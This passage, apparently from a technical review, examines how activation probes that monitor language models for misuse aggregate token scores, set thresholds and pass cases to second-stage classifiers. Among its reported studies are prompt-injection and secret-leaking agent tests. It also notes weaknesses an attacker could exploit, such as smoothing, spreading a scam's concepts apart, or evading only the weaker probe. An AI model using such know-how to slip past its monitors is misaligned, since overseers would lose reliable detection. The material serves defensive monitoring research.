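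Here p(t) = σ(m(t)/2), which gives high-scoring windows more weight, and μ is the average of the window means with the same weights. V is zero if all windows score the same and grows if one stands out. He and colleagues multiply V by 0.01 and add it to the loss. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well tended to make the probe worse, probably because a harmful conversation can contain evidence in several separate places. The top-K rule and the penalty apply only during training. In use, a moving average with a weight of 0.1 smooths the probe's scores.

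### One spike and a longer burst

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds 0, harmless text scores −4 at every token, and one ambiguous word scores +6. The maximum is 6, which triggers an alarm. The mean over 16 tokens that include the word is (6 − 15 × 4)/16 = −3.375, which does not. A moving average that has settled at −4 rises to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = +1 if the newest score has a weight of 0.5, which triggers an alarm, but only to −3 if the weight is 0.1.

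If the high scores continue for n tokens, the moving average reaches 6 − 10(1 − a)ⁿ, and the 16-token mean is (10n − 64)/16 for n up to 16.

| Rule | After one high token | After four in a row | High tokens in a row needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | 1 | 5.38 | 1 |
| 10-token mean | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Moving average, weight 0.1 | −3 | −0.56 | 5 |
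| 16-token mean | −3.375 | −1.5 | 7 |
| Mean of a 1,000-token text | −3.99 | −3.96 | 401 |

If the four high tokens come from a real request for help with an attack, the last four rules in the table miss it. They would treat a wrong meaning that lasted four tokens the same way, because the scores are the same. People who know that a monitor smooths its scores may also try to exploit that.

A developer wouldn't keep the same threshold for every rule, though. Under the 16-token mean, bursts of one, two, three and four tokens reach −3.375, −2.75, −2.125 and −1.5, so a threshold of −2 would flag only the four-token burst. Under the maximum, all four bursts reach 6, so no threshold can separate them. Averaging gives longer bursts higher scores, which helps only if real warnings last longer than wrong meanings. In practice, a lower threshold would also flag more of the ordinary variation in harmless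 text.

The example also assumes a long harmless stretch before the ambiguous word. Kramár and colleagues start their moving average at 0. If the first token of a message scores +6, even a weight of 0.1 brings the average to 0.6, which triggers an alarm. A command that begins with "Kill" therefore gets less protection from false alarms than one that begins with "In the terminal", unless the developer starts the average at a typical harmless score.

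In the ten-token question "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", the invented scores peaked at 2.0 on "child". A moving average that starts at 0 with a weight of 0.5 reaches 0.66 on that token and raises an alarm. With a weight of 0.1, it never rises above −0.6.

### Do eight windows mean eight pieces of evidence?

He and colleagues intend the top-K rule to require support from several parts of a text. But the 16-token windows advance one token at a time, so neighbouring windows share 15 tokens.

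A burst of seven tokens lies completely inside 16 − 7 + 1 = 10 windows. In the worked example, each of these has a mean of 0.375, so the eight highest also average 0.375 and a single seven-token burst satisfies the K = 8 rule. A six-token burst fails whether the rule uses one window or eight, so with these numbers, requiring eight windows is no stricter than requiring one. Requiring 16 would be slightly stricter, because a seven-token burst would then average −0.09.

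The rule doesn't add up weak evidence from different places either. If a text contains two four-token bursts far apart, no window scores above −1.5, so the average of the best eight windows can't either. To require separate pieces of evidence, a developer would have to use windows that don't overlap.

The rule doesn't require separate evidence, but it may still help during training by making the probe less dependent on single words. When the eight best windows are neighbours, they cover 23 tokens, so the optimiser adjusts the probe to a longer stretch of text than it would with one window.

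### Training without punishing a harmless opening

To avoid penalising low scores on a harmless opening, Cunningham and colleagues give most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring windows. The loss is

L = w(16)·B(16) + w(17)·B(17) + … + w(T)·B(T)

w(t) = e^m(t) / [e^m(16) + e^m(17) + … + e^m(T)]

B(t) is the binary cross-entropy between the label and σ(m(t)), the probability for the window ending at token t. The softmax weights w(t) add up to 1.

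For example, if an exchange has ten windows that score −4 and one that scores 3, the ten low windows together get less than 1 per cent of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.66 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 0.29 | 3.02 |

In the harmful exchange, equal weights penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening low scores. The softmax weights almost remove that penalty. In the harmless exchange, they make the penalty for the one false peak about ten times as large. Softmax weighting suits a monitor that checks every token, because a single alarm is enough to block the rest of the answer.

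The method protects only openings that already score low. It doesn't help at "How do I kill", where a Linux question and a threat get the same score because the causal mask hides the words that follow.

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes with and without smoothing and with and without the softmax weights, then tested them on the same attacks they had used to compare layers. The probe with neither change did worst. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. Probes trained with two other losses, both based on the highest probability so far, did less well than the probe with both changes.

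They also varied the window length. Performance improved up to about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer windows. This is direct evidence that smoothing helps in a weapons monitor. But the test measured how many attacks the probe missed at a fixed refusal rate, so it can't show whether smoothing helped by suppressing wrong meanings, other isolated peaks or noise.

### Longer evidence in weapons conversations

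He and colleagues report that their training method raised the true positive rate by 35.55 per cent over strong earlier probes of the same kind, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They appear to mean percentage points, since most of the other gains they report are simple differences between two scores. The next table shows results for the two parts of the method separately, using the AUROC variant that emphasises low false positive rates.

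| Topic and model | 16-token windows with softmax-weighted loss | Top-K windows | Top-K windows with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Biology, Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 77.7 | 80.5 |
| Biology, Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Chemistry, Gemma-2-9B | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 |

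The gains are large in biology, and most come from the top-K rule. In chemistry they are only two to three points, and Llama's results there varied by about that much between repeated training runs.

He and colleagues also changed the weight of the moving average after training. Both the old and the new probe performed steadily worse as the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Longer averages were better over this range, so the best weight could be below 0.1, the lowest tested.

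These exchanges average about 3,000 tokens, long enough for evidence to persist over many tokens. On a set of general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens (still longer than a one-line question about Linux), the new probe beat the older one by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. For Llama, a fine-tuned language model did much better than either probe, scoring 74.0 against 66.5 for the new one. He and colleagues suspect that short texts give a streaming probe too little information, though the labels in that set are also less precise.

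The method did not do especially well on the errors it was designed to prevent. On the 448 harmless prompts containing names of toxins and pathogens, its ordinary AUROC was 1.5 points higher than the older probe's for Llama and 2.7 points higher for Qwen, but another method did better on both models. Averaging also cannot prevent the errors on the disease-game questions and the long technical conversations, because the alarming terms appear throughout.

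### Attacks hidden in very long inputs

The choice of rule matters much more for long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The attack prompts contained a short harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

| Aggregation rule | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
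|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Moving average, weight 0.5 | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Mean with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Sum of several maximums | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with learned weights | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both use linear probes trained in the same way but combine the scores differently. The mean missed nearly every long attack. If 100 tokens score +6 among 900,000 that score −4, the mean is still −3.999. The moving average caught almost all of these attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about computer security. This fits the worked example, where one high token was enough to trigger an alarm at this weight. The security set seems small, since all of its percentages fit a total of 61 conversations.

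The rule in the fourth row, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, computes several scores for every token, takes the maximum of each score across the text and adds these maximums together. Rules like this tend to raise false alarms in long texts, because every extra token is another chance to pass the threshold. If one harmless token in a million passed it at random, a text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59 per cent. One version of MultiMax with 20 scores per token flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

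Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short texts, which makes this problem worse. When they also trained a probe with learned weights on long texts, it flagged 1.2 per cent of the long harmless prompts and missed 1.3 per cent of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The maximum of rolling means came close to these error rates with training on short texts alone. A ten-token window is short enough that the surrounding code doesn't dilute the attack, and long enough that one odd token rarely triggers an alarm.

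### How fast a local disturbance fades

None of these experiments measured how many tokens a peak lasts. The closest evidence comes from typing errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (*Latent Undertow*, 2026) replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared the activations with those for the correct text. In three models, the activation at the mistyped token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees.

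The disturbance faded quickly, and about ten tokens after the error the change in angle was less than 15 per cent of its original size. The causal mask prevents later tokens from correcting the activation at the error itself, but later activations become increasingly similar to those for the correct text.

David and colleagues then tested how typing errors affect probes that detect malicious requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They either made about three small changes, mostly near the end of a message, or put a typing error in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points the true positive rate fell at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

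| What the probe reads | A few changes, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, with maximums | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over just 16 tokens nearly removed the effect of the first kind of error. It helped much less when errors were everywhere, because there were few undisturbed tokens to outweigh them. Wrong meanings could cause a similar problem in computing manuals, where terms such as "kill", "child", "orphan" and "zombie" often occur close together. When David and colleagues put two typing errors about two tokens apart, the change at later tokens was around 1.6 times as large as with one error.

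Their best remedy adds about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, reads the probe at the end of that text instead of averaging, and discards the text before the model answers. The typing errors then lowered the last-token probe's performance by only 0.6 points instead of 12. For an ambiguous word, the method would let the probe read an activation that comes after the whole question and some distance from the word. However, the added tokens can still draw on the activations at "kill", and nobody seems to have tested the method on ambiguous words. The probes were also much weaker on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. At the same false positive rate, they caught only 47 per cent of malicious requests in such text with the new method, and 39 per cent without it.

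A typing error is an imperfect substitute for an ambiguous word. With a typing error, the rest of the sentence usually makes the intended word clear at once, but the wrong reading of "How do I kill a child" lasts until "process" appears. The angle also measures the total change in the activation, and only part of that change may be in the direction the probe reads.

### One token or the whole chain of thought

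In the first version of their study of reasoning models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that probes using averages or the last token were hardly better than chance at predicting a harmful answer, while probes using maximums reached an AUROC of up to 95 per cent.

The result for averages came from a rounding error. The probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by only about 1, but the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart at that size. Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated the calculation at higher precision and found a mean AUROC of 92.5 per cent for maximums, 91.3 for averages and 72.0 for the last token. Maximums beat averages in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and training data, and both methods beat the last token in all 28.

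So the remaining difference is between reading one token and reading many. Even the small lead for maximums may not come from the aggregation rule, because the probe based on maximums used small neural networks, while the other two used a simpler statistical classifier. That probe also took the maximum of each component of the transformed activation before computing a score, as Schwarz's probes did with the raw activations, so the result is only weak evidence about a monitor that takes the highest token score.

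Goodfire's *reasoning theater* reports an even larger gap in accuracy between probes that read one token and probes that combine many. The probes predicted which of four answers a reasoning model would choose. Those that combined tokens with learned weights were right 88 per cent of the time, and those that read a single token were right at most 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

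Averages work well here and fail in the long Gemini prompts, probably because the signal is spread over much more of the text here. A typical chain of thought in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' safety tests had about 600 tokens, and a model preparing a harmful answer may show signs of it throughout. In the Gemini tests, the attack made up a tiny part of the prompt.

### Choosing a window length

In people, an unwanted meaning usually fades within a second, and in the "bugs" experiment it was gone four syllables after the word. This doesn't convert to a fixed number of tokens, because a long chemical name and a short common word can differ greatly in syllables per token. More importantly, fading in a model depends on clues in the text rather than on elapsed time, so the score after "kill" may fall one token later or twenty.

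What matters for the window is how long the high scores last and how high they are. Suppose n tokens in a row score h, all others score b, and the threshold is θ. A window of M tokens, at least as long as the burst, stays silent if

M ≥ n(h − b)/(θ − b)

With the scores from the worked example, this means M ≥ 2.5n. If "kill a child" produced three high scores, a window of at least 8 tokens would prevent the alarm. If the clue came only after ten high scores, the window would need at least 25 tokens. But a real four-token warning would trigger an alarm only with a window of 9 tokens or fewer, so a window of 8 or 9 tokens would avoid both errors in the first case, and no window would in the second.

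For monitoring long conversations about weapons, the existing experiments support starting with a window of about 16 tokens, or a moving average with a weight near 0.1. For short attacks inside very long inputs, the Gemini results support a window of about 10 tokens. The results on typing errors suggest that many local disturbances are weak after ten tokens, so both values are plausible for ambiguous words too. But these results don't justify either value, because no experiment has measured how long a probe's score stays high after an ambiguous word.

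A developer could measure this by running the probe on harmless questions with ambiguous words and on real attacks, and recording the length and height of each burst. If attacks produce clearly longer bursts, a window between the two lengths will reduce false alarms with little loss in detection. If the bursts have the same length and height, no window length will separate attacks from harmless questions.

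## Setting thresholds and deciding what an alarm does

Smoothing makes a single high-scoring token less likely to trigger an alarm, but a monitor that checks every token of a long conversation can still misfire at any of thousands of tokens. Developers therefore need to know what share of whole conversations trigger a false alarm. They also need to decide whether an alarm blocks the answer or only prompts a closer look.

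### How rare errors add up

If a monitor makes n independent checks and each has a probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that every check stays silent. A rate of 5 per cent per check becomes 40.1 per cent over ten checks. A rate of 0.01 per cent per token becomes about 26 per cent over 3,000 tokens, roughly the average length of the weapons conversations in He and colleagues' tests.

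The checks aren't really independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and neighbouring windows share most of their scores, so one odd word can push several combined scores over the threshold. If nothing is known about the dependence, R can lie anywhere in the range

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor wrongly flags a fraction p of tokens and each conversation has n tokens, the share of conversations with at least one false alarm, R, depends on how the errors are spread. R equals p if the monitor wrongly flags either every token in a conversation or none, and np (as long as that is at most 1) if no conversation contains more than one error. For conversations of 3,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.01 per cent per token, R can be anywhere from 0.01 to 30 per cent, so we can tell very little from the rate per token about how many conversations will set off an alarm.

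For example, 1,000 harmless conversations of 3,000 tokens each would contain about 300 false peaks at this rate. If the peaks fell at random, about 259 conversations would have at least one. If they all came from words like "kill" in 30 conversations about Linux, only those 30 would have any, and all the false alarms would fall on Linux users.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this clustering in an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The agent, based on Qwen3-32B, held a secret, and a second agent pressed for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the activations before each of the first agent's outputs, with a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of outputs in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. Conversations in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 outputs. If the errors were independent, about 69 per cent of these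 conversations would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 59 per cent, so the clustering only slightly reduced the share of conversations with a false alarm.

A stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty of these conversations cut the share of leaks the probe caught from 82 to 21 per cent.

### What counts as one case

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the problem of dependent checks by counting a harmless text as one false alarm if any step in it crosses the threshold. They then set the threshold on whole texts. If k of n harmless texts raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable for a limit ε when

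(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If the threshold is set using 99 harmless texts (the calibration texts) and the limit on false alarms is 5 per cent, at most four of those texts may raise an alarm. The limit holds on average over the possible sets of calibration texts, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. *E-valuator* (2025) instead runs a statistical test at every step, which limits the false alarm rate over the whole sequence and doesn't assume that the scores are independent.

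Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that one text may still be too small a unit. If an agent retries a task ten times and each attempt can set off an alarm, the user experiences this as one interrupted task. Gao therefore gives each task the highest score among its safe attempts:

Z = the largest score among the task's safe attempts

false alarm rate at threshold t = the share of tasks with Z > t

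Gao also asks how many harmless tasks a developer needs to be confident in a threshold. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score from m independent harmless tasks. The actual false alarm rate can exceed 5 per cent only if none of those tasks came from the highest-scoring 5 per cent of harmless tasks. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5 per cent at m = 59. So the developer needs 59 tasks to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 5 per cent.

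| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten attempts at the same task count as one case here, and so do a thousand tokens from the same conversation. Even with enough cases, the monitor may catch nothing at the resulting threshold.

### High AUROC, few detections

Gao applied these rules to four tests, setting the thresholds on cases that the monitors hadn't seen in training. One test used the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, and in another the goal was to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. Gao had already seen results on both benchmarks. In the other two tests, a probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. The goal in the first was to predict whether an agent would obey an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output, with ten attempts per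 task. In the second, it was to predict whether a web agent would fail its task. Some monitors read only activations, some only text, and some both.

| Test | Monitor reads | AUROC | At the 5% limit: false alarms, caught | At the 10% limit: false alarms, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
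| Hidden instructions | Activation at the last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Hidden instructions | Mean of all activations | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Failed web tasks | Activation at the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the test with hidden instructions, the monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5 per cent setting it caught none of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. The AUROC compares the scores of single attempts, while the threshold has to be above the highest score among up to ten safe attempts for nearly every task. A few high scores on harmless attempts can therefore raise the threshold above the scores of all the unsafe attempts while barely changing the AUROC, as in the earlier example of harmless questions containing "kill".

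Three other monitors in this test exceeded their 10 per cent false-alarm limit. The last-token probe raised false alarms on 18.7 per cent of the tasks with a safe attempt, and the text and combined monitors each did so on 20.0 per cent. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a rate as high as the probe's would have occurred only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the tasks must have differed in some way that affected false alarms. Reading activations wasn't the cause, since the text monitor exceeded its limit too.

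The web test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10 per cent limit, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

The test with hidden instructions is small, with one model, one kind of attack and two fewer unsafe tasks than Gao had planned. The results also depend on the number of attempts per task. At the 5 per cent limit, the combined monitor caught 14 per cent of unsafe tasks with one attempt and 3 per cent with ten. Activations did help with high-stakes conversations, where adding them to the text monitor raised detection at the same limit from 38 to 64 per cent.

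### Ambiguous words in the calibration data

A guarantee for a threshold covers only texts like those used to set it, so the calibration data must contain ambiguous words about as often as real traffic does. If a share q of harmless questions contain such a word, and the monitor misfires on a share a of these and a share b of the rest, then

overall false positive rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 30 per cent of harmless questions that contain an ambiguous word and 0.1 per cent of those that don't. If the calibration data contain no ambiguous words, the developer measures a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The actual rate is 1.0 per cent if these words occur in 3 per cent of real questions, and 6.1 per cent on a programming site where they occur in 20 per cent. If instead half the calibration questions contain an ambiguous word, the measured rate is about 15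 per cent, and the developer may raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses real attacks.

A random sample of traffic contains questions with ambiguous words in roughly the right proportion, but it may include few of them. If 3 per cent of questions contain an ambiguous word, a random sample of 59 has a 17 per cent chance of containing none. The sample's guarantee would still apply to traffic as a whole, but not to programmers alone. To guarantee a 5 per cent limit for questions with ambiguous words, a developer would need 59 such questions, which would take a random sample of about 2,000. Collecting them separately takes less work, provided the developer weights the results by how common such questions are in real traffic.

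An overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. In Gao's results, the text monitor's rate for hidden instructions at the 5 per cent limit was 2.7 per cent overall but 14.3 per cent for tasks in the chat program Slack, although the Slack figure is based on only two false alarms.

Evidence from company systems is more reassuring. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probes on short coding prompts. The probes flagged 0.1 to 1.9 per cent of these, depending on the design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, the systems refused less often, at 0.073 and 0.038 per cent. Neither result shows how the monitors did on questions with ambiguous words.

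### Blocking at once or passing the case on

If an alarm blocks the answer, the threshold has to be high enough that harmless users rarely reach it, but it can be much lower if the alarm only sends the exchange to a better classifier. The table uses invented figures to compare the two approaches for 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests.

| | Block at a high threshold | Pass on at a low threshold |
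|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests over the threshold | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmful requests over the threshold | 50 | 90 |
| Harmless requests blocked in the end | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful requests blocked in the end | 50 | 81 |

The example assumes that the second classifier clears 99 per cent of the harmless requests it receives and stops 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The two-stage system then catches more attacks and blocks fewer harmless requests, but it must run the second classifier about 5,000 times.

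In Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe passes some exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the model's answer together with the question. In the December 2025 trial, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts by people paid to attack the system.

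The final score combines both stages:

z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the final threshold is 0. If an ambiguous word gives a probe score of 3 and the classifier scores the whole question at −6, the final score is −1.05 and the user gets an answer. If the probe score is 6 instead, the final score is 0.6 and the system refuses, even though the classifier's score indicates that the question is clearly harmless. The second stage therefore makes false alarms from wrong meanings less likely but can't always prevent them.

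Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. The system treats scores below the lower one as harmless and scores above the upper one as attacks, and a language model judges the cases in between. The system sent about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error are wide. However, if a wrong meaning pushes the score past the upper threshold, the system blocks the text without anyone reading the rest of it.

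In their earlier work on classifiers that need less compute, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe followed by a stronger classifier sometimes performed better than that classifier alone. They suggest that the two make different mistakes, so the probe removes many harmless cases that the classifier would have flagged. But an attack that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the classifier, so an attacker may need to evade only the probe, which is the weaker stage.

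Raghav found no such benefit from requiring a text monitor to agree with the probe before stopping the agent. The combination caught at most 9 of 38 leaking conversations, while the probe alone caught 10. At such strict thresholds, the text monitors missed most leaks on their own, so requiring agreement discarded correct alarms. Raghav recommends a second reviewer with different information, such as a stronger model, a person or a check on the drafted reply. For an ambiguous word, the most useful extra information is the text that follows it.

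### The likeness to human word recognition

People seem to activate several meanings of a word and then use context to settle on one. A two-stage monitor works similarly, with a slow process rejecting possibilities that a fast one lets through. In both cases, an initial wrong meaning does little damage if the later step is reliable.

The comparison with human listeners is limited. A listener who hears "bug" chooses between meanings, such as an insect and a listening device, while a monitor only decides whether to act. Choosing a meaning also changes which meanings are active in the listener, but Anthropic's second classifier doesn't change the guarded model's activations. People settle on a meaning for nearly every ambiguous word they hear, whereas the second classifier checks only about one exchange in eighteen. If the probe misses a harmful meaning, no later part of the system checks for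 it.

The first stage also uses context, because a probe reads activations that already reflect the earlier words. Similarly, in the reordered access account, context affects people's understanding of a word from the start. The case for using the two-stage design depends on the measured error rates and costs, even though the human evidence makes the design seem natural.

### Rules that require several concepts

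Another way to stop one word from causing an alarm is to require several concepts together. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a small neural network to detect 23 concepts, such as making a threat, discussing taxes or writing a database query. People then combine these into rules:

- The rule for tax scams requires a threat and the topic of taxation.
- The rule for attacks on databases requires a query in the database language SQL and incorrect SQL syntax.

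The system can also give each rule a score, the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities:

S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_k)^(1/k)

If two concepts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.85. If the second probability is 0.01, the score drops to 0.09, and it would stay low even if the first concept were certain.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their rules with a classifier that used activations from the same model, Mistral-7B, but learned each kind of misuse as a whole. They tested both on 500 harmless conversations related to each kind. The classifier's false positive rate averaged 7 per cent overall and was 35 per cent for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information). The rules' rate averaged close to zero. All the other systems flagged one harmless conversation about SQL, but the rule did not, because nobody wrote faulty syntax on purpose.

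On more general conversations, though, the rules did worse, flagging 8.8 per cent of one set and 0.8 per cent of another, compared with 3 per cent and none for the classifier. The paper's results also vary. For online shopping scams, one comparison gives the rules a false positive rate of 14 per cent, while the main results give zero. A language model wrote all the misuse conversations and the related harmless ones, so the low rates may not hold for real users.

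The extra alarms may arise because a concept that appears at any token usually counts as present for the whole conversation. Suppose "How do I kill this frozen program?" briefly activates the concept of a threat, and a thousand tokens later the user asks about a tax return. The conversation now meets both conditions of the tax scam rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that the rules can also use shorter windows. Requiring both concepts within 50 tokens, for example, would prevent this false alarm, but a scammer could then avoid detection by keeping the threat and the tax demand more than 50 tokens apart.

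A rule that raises an alarm only when two or more concepts appear together should prevent false alarms caused by a single ambiguous word, or by noise, if nothing else in the text fits the rule. If two concepts each appear by mistake in 2 per cent of conversations and the mistakes are independent, both appear by mistake in only 0.04 per cent. But if the same word causes both mistakes, both can appear in as many as 2 per cent.

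Rules that require several concepts still raise false alarms when harmless text contains all of them. A student asking why an SQL query has a syntax error could satisfy the database rule, and a player of a disease game discusses both a pathogen and how to spread it. Extra conditions also cause more misses. If two detectors each catch 90 per cent of real cases and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both to fire catches 81 per cent.

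### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a delay

Where to put the thresholds depends on what each error costs. Let wrongly blocking a user cost F, letting a harmful request through cost H, and checking a case further cost c, including the delay. If p is the probability of harm and the further check is always right, the expected costs are

answer: p·H

check: c

block: (1 − p)·F

Suppose blocking a harmless request incurs a loss of F = 1, answering a harmful one incurs H = 20, and checking a request incurs c = 0.05. If the monitor can't check requests, blocking has a lower expected loss than answering when the probability of harm, p, is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If it can, it should let a request through when p is below 0.25 per cent, check it when p is between 0.25 and 95 per cent, and block it without checking when p is above 95 per cent.

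In the invented example of a command that arrives one word at a time, 30 per cent of texts that begin "Kill the child" turn out to be harmful, compared with 0.2 per cent of those that begin "Kill the child process". A monitor that can only answer or block would block at "child". One with a second stage would check the command at that point, but would no longer need to after the word "process". As the burden of a check (c) increases, checking is the best choice over a narrower range of probabilities of harm. At c = 0.5, that range is 2.5 to 50 per cent.

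Developers must also decide how much to weight each kind of false alarm. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on ordinary traffic affects far more people. A false alarm on an everyday question about killing a process would count 25 times as much if the developer classed the question as ordinary traffic rather than as a security question.

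Waiting for more evidence can improve detection. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored solutions to math problems, simple thresholds flagged wrong answers after about half the steps on average. The sequential tests from *E-valuator* caught more of the wrong answers, but much later.

Raising an alarm earlier may not be possible. In Raghav's development data, the probe predicted whether the agent was about to leak the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC was 0.75 one output earlier, and 0.53, close to chance, for predicting whether the agent would ever leak it. A developer can instead hold back the output while a second check runs. This delays the agent only when the probe fires, and a false alarm then delays the task rather than ending it.

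Once the model has started to answer, how long a monitor can safely wait depends on what the model is doing. Instructions for building a weapon usually take many sentences, so waiting another 16 tokens reveals little of them. A command that deletes a database does its damage in one step, so the check has to finish before the command runs.
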